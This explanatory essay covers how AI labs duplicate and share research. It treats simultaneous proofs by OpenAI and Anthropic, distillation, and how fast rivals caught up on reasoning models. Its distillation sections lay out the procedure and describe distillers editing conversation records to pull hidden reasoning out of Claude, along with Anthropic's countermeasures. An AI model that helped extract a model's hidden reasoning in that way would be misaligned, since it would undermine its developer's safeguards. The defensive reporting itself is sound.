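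If Merton was right, two labs will often make the same discovery, and outsiders will hear about only some of these cases. But some repetition would happen by chance, as with the five labs that each had a 20% chance of success. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two men would grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Merton's counts of double, triple and quadruple discoveries were 179, 51 and 17. Pure chance would produce a similar pattern, although scientists don't choose their problems at random.

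In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved some of the same famous problems within days or hours of each other. In each case, it matters whether the labs used different methods, whether the second result added anything, and whether either lab knew what the other was doing.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy every condition in a list, when each condition can be met in any of three ways. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of choices, n, so that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

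OpenAI announced on October 26 that this was false, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n × log log n ÷ √(log n), slower than any fixed multiple of n.

Anthropic may have made the discovery first. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The OpenAI paper is dated October 25, but OpenAI's model could have found the result much earlier. Anthropic describes the discoveries as independent and concurrent. This is one company's account, but the timing doesn't contradict it.

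The second paper seems to have added little to the result itself. OpenAI's algorithm works when each condition offers any fixed number of options, while Anthropic's paper is about the case with three. Both algorithms count all the solutions instead of only checking whether one exists. The methods may be related, but two quite different algorithms could also do this. Researchers who wanted an easier explanation could soon turn to simpler proofs posted by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

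If this was duplication, it was probably cheap. Anthropic's model produced 14 million output tokens to find the algorithm, which would cost $1,400 even at an assumed price of $100 per million. Failed attempts, checking the proof and training the model would add to the total, but Anthropic would have trained the model anyway.

### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant is a number that computers can calculate quickly from a square grid of numbers. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, but nobody knew a fast way to calculate it. The statement VP ≠ VNP means that no fast way exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, describe the question of whether this is true as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose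 answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Anthropic released a proof on November 23, US time, and OpenAI released another 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to *After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP is proved* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. Anthropic's paper had 70 pages and 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI's had 30 pages and 440,000 lines.

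Commentators disagree about how similar the two labs' methods were. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought they looked similar in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), though he said he did not yet understand much of them. He described both as a complicated kind of compression followed by diagonalization, an old technique for building something that differs from every item on a list. Xinzhiyuan wrote that the labs took different routes. *Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps, which is consistent with much of what the other two wrote.

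The proofs also establish different things, though both settled the same famous question. Anthropic showed that the number of operations grows at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, but Xinzhiyuan reports that its paper also covers calculations that only approximate the permanent, however closely.

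OpenAI says it had the result on November 6, but Xinzhiyuan notes that OpenAI gave no evidence. Writing 440,000 lines of Lean code in under four hours would have been hard, so OpenAI had probably found its proof before Anthropic's appeared. The timing of the releases is less likely to be a coincidence, because a lab with a finished proof has a good reason to publish when its rival does, to avoid looking further behind.

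The labs did not work in complete isolation. Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript among its more than one hundred references. OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical results by then, and both labs' models could draw on them. Some of the similarity may therefore be spillover from one lab's work to the other's.

### Disputed credit over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced that this could happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

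Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted a statement about his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and his dealings with OpenAI. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) say in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had checked three results in Lean and were holding back a fourth, about a variant of the equations, until they had checked it too.

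According to a September 2026 Live Science article, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says its model could not have learned from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months.

OpenAI's result came from an idea that spread from one group to another if Buckmaster is right, or from two groups independently nearing a solution to the same problem if OpenAI is right. Until someone settles the dispute, the case can't count as evidence for either.

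The later work wasn't redundant. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's. They would not have found this proof if they had stopped in September because OpenAI seemed to have solved the problem.

### Why famous problems may exaggerate the overlap

Any lab can find a list of famous open problems, and all the labs have reasons to work on them, since solving one is good publicity and a program like Lean can check the answer. Research on training models has no such list. Each lab decides what to test, and the best choice depends on its own data, software and chips.

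A few shared discoveries are unsurprising if labs try many of the same problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results after trying its model on about 4,000 problems, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. If Anthropic had tried the same 4,000 and also solved 372, the labs would have about 372 × 372 ÷ 4,000, or 35, solved problems in common, even with no connection between which problems each lab solved. The number would be higher if the same problems were easier for both. Shared discoveries also get much more attention than the rest.

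The labs also solved different problems. A day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster algorithms for two classic problems, including finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Aaronson credits the crucial idea to an Anthropic model. OpenAI's release included only partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Claude and Alpöge proved in November. But Merton's warning applies here too, since OpenAI might have finished its own proof if Anthropic had not published first.

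Labs that choose the same problem may produce different findings. Mathematicians measure the speed of matrix multiplication by an exponent, ω, which is 3 for the method taught in school and can't be below 2. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, recount that Google DeepMind lowered the best known value to 2.37117 in August, and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that 2.25 is the best possible. DeepMind's finding was new when it appeared, but if OpenAI's work didn't depend on it, a better result would have followed two months later anyway. Whether DeepMind's effort was duplication depends on whether OpenAI needed its finding, and on how useful that finding was during those two months.

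Labs may reach the same answer by different methods. After OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, Anthropic employees gave their Claude Mythos model the same problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos often took a different approach from OpenAI's model. Mythos's solution came later, so this wasn't a simultaneous discovery.

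Still, overlap in training research could be greater than in mathematics. The labs want similar improvements to similar models, and they hire from the same small group of specialists. They have adopted some of the same methods within months of each other, such as those for training reasoning models. Because they keep failed experiments secret, they are also more likely to repeat each other's. The mathematical cases show that two labs can reach the same result independently, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens in the research that uses most of the compute.

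### What an auditor would need to see

The most direct way to measure duplication would be for an outside auditor to compare labs' experiment records without showing any lab another's secrets. The public figures Anthropic has proposed on how labs divide their compute wouldn't be enough, because two labs could each report spending 30% of their research compute on reinforcement learning and have no experiments in common.

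For each experiment, including the failures, the auditor would need to know what question it was meant to answer, what the researchers changed, when it ran, how much compute it used and what it found. The auditor could then look for experiments that answered a question another lab had already answered, and add up the compute they used. For example, if one lab spent 40,000 chip-hours on a test and another later spent 60,000 on the same test, up to 60,000 of the 100,000 chip-hours would be duplication.

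Some of those 60,000 hours might have been worth spending even if the labs had shared everything. A training method that works on one lab's models can fail on another's, so the second lab may need to test it anyway. The auditor could estimate how often this retesting is needed by checking how often matching experiments gave different results. If the results nearly always agreed, most of the repeated tests were unnecessary.

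The auditor couldn't save much work by taking a small sample from every lab. If the auditor drew a random 10% of the experiments at each of two labs, the sample would include both halves of only about 1% of the matching pairs. It would be better to draw 10% from one lab and search the other lab's complete records, which would find about 10% of the pairs.

Labs would probably resist, since these records are among their most valuable assets. They might be more willing to hand over two-year-old records, which would reveal less about current models. The dates would still show which lab learned something first and how long the others took to find it independently.

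## How findings travel from one lab to another

A lab doesn't have to repeat a rival's experiment if it can learn the result some other way. Labs learn about each other's work from papers, new employees, published models, the answers a rival's model gives, and gossip.

Industrial secrets rarely last long. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in the 1980s and found that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. But AI labs can run many experiments in a year, so even a secret that lasts a few months can lead to much duplicated work.

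It also matters whether a rival copies a finding or a capability. A finding is knowledge about how to build a better model, such as which rewards teach it to fix software bugs, while a capability is something the finished model can do, such as fixing the bugs. A lab that learns the finding can use it again in its next model, but a lab that copies only the capability may need to copy again when the other lab improves its model.

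### Papers and technical reports

A good paper gives rivals free access to a method and the evidence that it works. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and in 2022 DeepMind published its finding about training smaller models on more data, so every lab could use both. Readers still have to check that a method works on their own models, and papers rarely describe failed attempts.

The leading labs have since become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, training method and compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year doubles it in six months, so by the time rivals read about a new method, the lab could already be using it on a much larger scale.

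By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing mathematical proofs written by their models, but little about how they had trained those models. DeepSeek and Moonshot explain their methods in much more detail. Epoch AI notes that big labs still follow the academic literature, and that they and poorer labs can copy each other equally easily. Papers about training may therefore now help the richest labs more than others.

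### Staff who change jobs

Researchers who change labs bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. If a new employee says that a method stopped working on larger models, the new lab may be able to skip months of tests. The lab gets this knowledge as soon as the researcher arrives, but it goes out of date quickly because the old lab keeps working.

Some departures create whole new competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others later started Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

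SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. Engineers probably carried findings mostly toward Anthropic as well, although a count of job changes doesn't measure what each person knew or passed on.

Hiring is an expensive way to learn. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Senior people cost far more. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta disputed. The richest labs can outbid everyone else, though researchers do move to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

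The law does little to stop researchers from moving between labs in California, where most of the leading labs have their main offices. Since 1872, the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which forbid people to join a rival. Michigan, by contrast, began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident. A 2009 study by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still banned the agreements. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

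California employers can still sue over trade secrets, which can include the knowledge that something doesn't work, if a company paid to find that out and kept it secret. A researcher who warns a new employer about an old employer's failed experiment could therefore be breaking the law, even though the warning would prevent waste. But the old employer would struggle to prove that its rival avoided an experiment because of the warning.

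Cases about copied files are easier to bring, but it can still be hard to hold the new employer responsible. In 2025, xAI accused a former engineer of taking confidential files after he accepted a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI too, which denied wrongdoing. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had described what its former employees did without showing misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI revise the suit.

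### Open-weight models

When a company releases a model's weights, rivals can run the model, study it and train it further the same day, paying only for the chips. They may still not know why the developer made its choices, because even a detailed technical report usually leaves out most of the failed experiments.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in its own systems. It is harder to tell what more secretive labs have adopted. An anonymous blog post, insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), argues that OpenAI and Anthropic copied DeepSeek's methods for shrinking the memory a model needs for long texts. DeepSeek cut that memory from 389 gigabytes per million tokens in its first model to 0.89 in V4.1-Flash. The post's evidence is that Anthropic then cut its price for rereading stored text by 60%, and OpenAI cut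 its price by 80%. But this is very weak evidence of copying, because the labs could have cut prices in response to competition or because they had better chips or methods of their own.

Companies can also stop releasing open models whenever they like. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Meta was backing away from open releases, though it planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its next models, and that Alibaba was showing signs of backing away too. Baidu had moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success. Whether open models stay close to the frontier depends partly on which labs keep releasing them.

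### How distillation works

A lab can learn from a closed model by distilling it. The lab would typically do the following:

1. Choose a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and write many prompts that require it.
2. Send the prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and save its answers, along with its reasoning if possible.
3. Throw out bad answers, such as code that fails a test.
4. Train its own model, the student, to predict each token of the remaining answers.
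5. Improve the student further with reinforcement learning.

In the fourth step, for each token the teacher wrote, the student gets a penalty of –ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave that token. If the probability was 10%, the penalty is 2.3. Training changes the student's parameters to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.7 when the probability reaches 50%. After enough examples, the student starts to answer new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

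In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, not just the one it chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that companies can't do this with a rival's commercial model because it doesn't reveal all those probabilities. They can still use its answers in other ways, such as to clean up existing data or grade their own model's work.

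Distillation gives a student model some of the teacher's capabilities without the findings that produced them. If Anthropic discovered a better way to reward a model for writing code, a student trained on code Claude wrote could improve without its developers learning anything about the reward. They would avoid the cost of that discovery, but might have to make it themselves to improve their model further.

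A student model, trained on the answers of a teacher model, isn't always worse than its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation inside the company. But Anthropic could also use its own findings, in addition to the teacher's answers.

### What small models learned from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek publicly tested distillation when it released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. It trained Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. This table gives the scores Epoch AI reports on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

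| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came fairly close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The smallest student did well on MATH but poorly on the harder tests. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that random guessing would score on average.

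These scores don't show how much of the student models' ability came from R1 and how much they already had. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a more useful comparison, with a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. Training on R1's answers worked much better for this small model. The reinforcement learning version scored 47.0% on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled one, and 55.0% on GPQA, about 7 points below.

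The compute saved by distillation varies a lot by skill. Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. Across many tasks, it guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

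DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning, an advantage that rivals of the American labs lack. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide or summarize most of their models' reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. According to *Anthropic reports progress against distillation* (Xu, 2026), a student model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

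### Accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through services that resell it. This table shows how many exchanges (each a prompt and its response) Anthropic attributed to each company.

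| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

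Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference in the later stages of training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distill R1, so even DeepSeek's total might have mattered for a narrow skill.

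Copying at this scale is cheap. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost about $2 million to $5 million, while it spent $141 million on research compute in the twelve months that Denain and Wu studied. MiniMax would also have needed to filter the answers and train its model on them. Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, so working out how to use them is a research problem.

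The reported campaigns grew quickly. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protections, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the earlier counts.

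American security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both came out months after the original R1. The advisory may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't say so.

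The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said there was no evidence for this. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distill Chinese models. If Anthropic's account is right, the MiniMax case weakens the timing argument, because it suggests that copying can start within a day. In September, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the ministry's view that distillation is a normal way for models to learn from each other.

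Some independent experts also doubted the claim about Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The agencies later said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Chinese labs could have collected all this data and still owe most of their progress to their own research. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to them. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate the student model's own attempts, which a rival's answers can't replace, and the labs' published work shows that they are good at reinforcement learning. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American data, which only the accused companies could easily do.

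Distillation from Claude, at least, had become harder by late 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Xu explains that the figure refers to the model's reasoning. Editing the record of a conversation had let distillers try repeatedly to extract hidden reasoning, but new accounts can no longer do this. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and gave up payment for trillions of tokens.

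If a 90% cut applied to all of the nearly 200 million exchanges, about 20 million would remain, more than the February accusation alleged in total. Distillers can also switch to a model with weaker defenses, so Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defenses.

### Knowing that something works

Even if a developer explains nothing about a new model, rivals learn from it that a capability is possible, and can stop wondering whether the research is worth funding.

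For example, suppose a new training method would cost a lab $100 million to develop and would be worth $300 million if it worked. If the lab thinks the method has a 25% chance of working, it can expect only $75 million in return, so it doesn't try. If the lab then sees a rival's model and raises its estimate to 80%, the expected return rises to $240 million. The lab still doesn't know how the method works, but trying to develop it is now worth the cost.

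Epoch AI compares the way findings spread between labs to the four-minute mile, which a second runner achieved within weeks of Roger Bannister's first in 1954. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

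News of a capability reaches other labs instantly and for free. A lab can prevent this only by keeping the capability secret, for example by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one. Acting on the news takes longer, because even a lab that knew exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run.

This channel can increase duplication. If one release leads four other labs to look for the same method, all four may repeat the same failed experiments. They save the compute they would have spent on less promising ideas, but their research becomes more alike.

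### Gossip, suppliers and contractors

Engineers at rival companies often help each other. Eric von Hippel found in the 1980s that engineers at competing American steel mills routinely traded technical know-how, usually without a formal agreement. They expected favors in return, and shared information only when doing so wouldn't hurt their own company much.

Researchers at AI labs have plenty of chances to share what they've learned at conferences or with former colleagues. A remark such as "we gave up on that" could save a rival a lot of compute, but it could also be wrong, out of date or true only of one lab's models. Labs try to prevent leaks with confidentiality agreements and by limiting which employees can see which projects, but nobody has good data on how much information still gets out.

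Suppliers can also see some of a lab's plans. Contractors that write training examples or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning can tell which skills a lab wants to improve, and they may work for several labs at once. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a major supplier of training data, for about $14 billion in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with the company. Reuters reported that Scale's customers worried about revealing their research priorities to Meta.

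A cloud provider might learn how many chips a lab uses and when it starts a large run. This information is more sensitive now that Anthropic and Google rent computing power from SpaceX, a competitor. But a provider that can see how busy its chips are doesn't necessarily know what the lab is testing. Suppliers mostly reveal what a lab is working on and seldom reveal its findings.

### Why the richest labs can stay ahead

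*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why poorer labs might not soon catch up even if every finding spread instantly. Better chips and training methods let a lab get more from each dollar. This has an "access effect", because more organizations can afford a given capability, and a "performance effect", because every organization, including the richest, can build a better model with the same budget.

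The cost of a given capability can fall fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price. The table applies that rate to three labs with fixed budgets and shows how much each lab's training would have cost at the start.

| Lab's budget | At the start | After two years | After four years |
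|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Suppose a capability initially costs $1 billion to train. The richest lab gets it immediately, the second richest after two years and the third after four. But the richest lab keeps improving, and can always do ten times as much training as the second.

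The calculation assumes that budgets stay the same, that all labs get the same efficiency gains and that each lab uses only its own models. Pilz and colleagues recognize that these assumptions are unrealistic. The largest investors have increased their spending fastest and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead over poorer labs. Open-weight models and access to rivals' models give poorer labs another way to get advanced capabilities.

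The lead also shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer company had little left to improve. If AI models reached a similar ceiling in programming, the leading models could improve little while cheaper ones caught up. In other work, such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

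A leaked training method is less likely to close the gap between labs with very different computing budgets. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and only about 10% more than Google DeepMind by the median estimates. If OpenAI led DeepMind because of one secret training method, a leak could remove most of that lead. The same leak would help a much poorer lab, but wouldn't give it the compute to match either of them.

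### How the channels compare

No study has measured all these channels in the same way, so the rankings below are a judgment based on the evidence above. A rank of 1 is the fastest or most complete. Completeness is how much of a finding a rival learns, including how the method works and what failed. Open-weight releases include any technical report published with them.

| Channel | Speed | Completeness | Typical delay | Capability copied directly |
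|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that something works | 1 | 5 | None after release | None |
| Open-weight models | 2 | 2 | Hours to weeks after release | All of the released model's |
| Model outputs | 3 | 6 | Weeks to months after release | Part, mainly in the skills targeted |
| Gossip, suppliers and contractors | 4 | 4 | Days to months, if at all | None |
| Staff who change jobs | 5 | 1 | Months | None |
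| Papers without a model | 6 | 3 | Months to years, if at all | None |

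## How quickly rivals catch up, and what reasoning models show

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. By the end of February 2025, six other companies had released reasoning models. This is the best-documented case of AI labs catching up with a rival, because some of those companies published their methods in detail.

### How a model learns to reason

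In 2022, Google researchers showed that language models answer hard questions better if they write out their working first. To build a reasoning model, a lab trains a language model to do this at length, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The model gets a problem, such as a math question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each of which can run to thousands of words.
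3. A program marks each final answer right or wrong, ignoring the working.
4. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely.

After training on many thousands of problems, the model tends to write longer reasoning, check its results and abandon approaches that aren't working. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning for it to learn from. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without any such examples, and its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

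The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 15% of its attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 1.6%, so training usually has nothing to reinforce.

### From o1-preview to R1 and its successors

OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores rose with more training and with more time to reason before answering. The full o1 solved 74% of AIME problems on a single try, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI didn't publish the training method, the data or the amount of compute. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

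| Date | Days after o1-preview | Developer and model | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Scores and visible reasoning |
| November 28, 2024 | 77 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Weights, little about the method |
| December 19, 2024 | 98 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Visible reasoning, little about the method |
| January 20, 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and a detailed paper |
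| January 20, 2025 | 130 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | A detailed paper, no weights |
| February 24, 2025 | 165 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Visible reasoning, little about the method |
| March 5, 2025 | 174 | Alibaba QwQ-32B | Weights and a short description |
| March 25, 2025 | 194 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scores, little about the method |

The sixth company was xAI, which released Grok 3 in February.

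DeepSeek's paper described each stage of R1's training. Unusually, it also described two ideas that had failed: grading every step of the model's reasoning instead of just the answer, and searching through a tree of possible next steps. Moonshot reported strong results without either technique. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used similar techniques, so other labs probably spent compute on the same failed ideas before DeepSeek published.

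DeepSeek seems to have used much less compute to train R1 than OpenAI used to train o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little, so the tenfold difference is mainly between the two companies' starting models. It is poor evidence of how much compute either company used to teach its model to reason. Neither figure includes failed experiments.

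### Copying, parallel work or an idea whose time had come

If the followers copied OpenAI, they got its discovery cheaply. If they were already working on reasoning models, several labs were paying for the same discovery at once. The discovery may also have become easy enough that any well-equipped lab would soon have made it.

The main evidence for copying is the timing. Nobody had released a comparable model before o1-preview, and then six companies did in under six months. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. But DeepSeek couldn't simply have trained R1 on o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden it. R1-Zero's results also show that a model can learn to reason without imitating another model's worked solutions, although its original training text may have included some writing by OpenAI's models. The followers more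 likely copied OpenAI's goal than its method.

There is better evidence that some rival labs had started work on reasoning models before OpenAI released o1-preview. In February 2024, seven months before that release, DeepSeek described GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning it later used for R1. It had already used GRPO to improve a model's mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to prove competition theorems in a form that a computer could check. After R1's release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, who had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

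The third explanation depends on how good the starting models had become. DeepSeek later reported that the same kind of training had done little to improve AIME scores when it tried smaller, weaker models. If a method works only on strong enough models, several labs will discover that it works at about the same time, as each builds one. The other ingredients, including written-out working and automatic checking, were public by then.

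The evidence best fits a mixture of the three explanations. Several labs had most of the ingredients, and they learned from o1 that the combination was worth much more compute. Pure copying is the least likely explanation, since OpenAI had disclosed too little to copy. We can't tell from the dates how long the followers would have taken if OpenAI had said nothing. If DeepSeek would have built R1 by the summer of 2025 anyway, OpenAI's announcement saved it a few months.

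Release dates also don't show exactly when each lab made the discovery. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags may be longer than the table suggests. But Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet turning a working method into a product.

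### How far behind the followers are

To measure lags across many skills, Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test, so that this formula fits the observed results as well as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(–slope × (capability – difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The formula links all the tests, so Epoch AI can compare models that didn't take exactly the same ones.

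According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A rival that didn't adopt reasoning would therefore have fallen behind quickly.

| Comparison | Skills tested | Average or latest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | General (ECI) | 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months |
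| Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese models have lagged US models by 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did nine months later, in January 2026.

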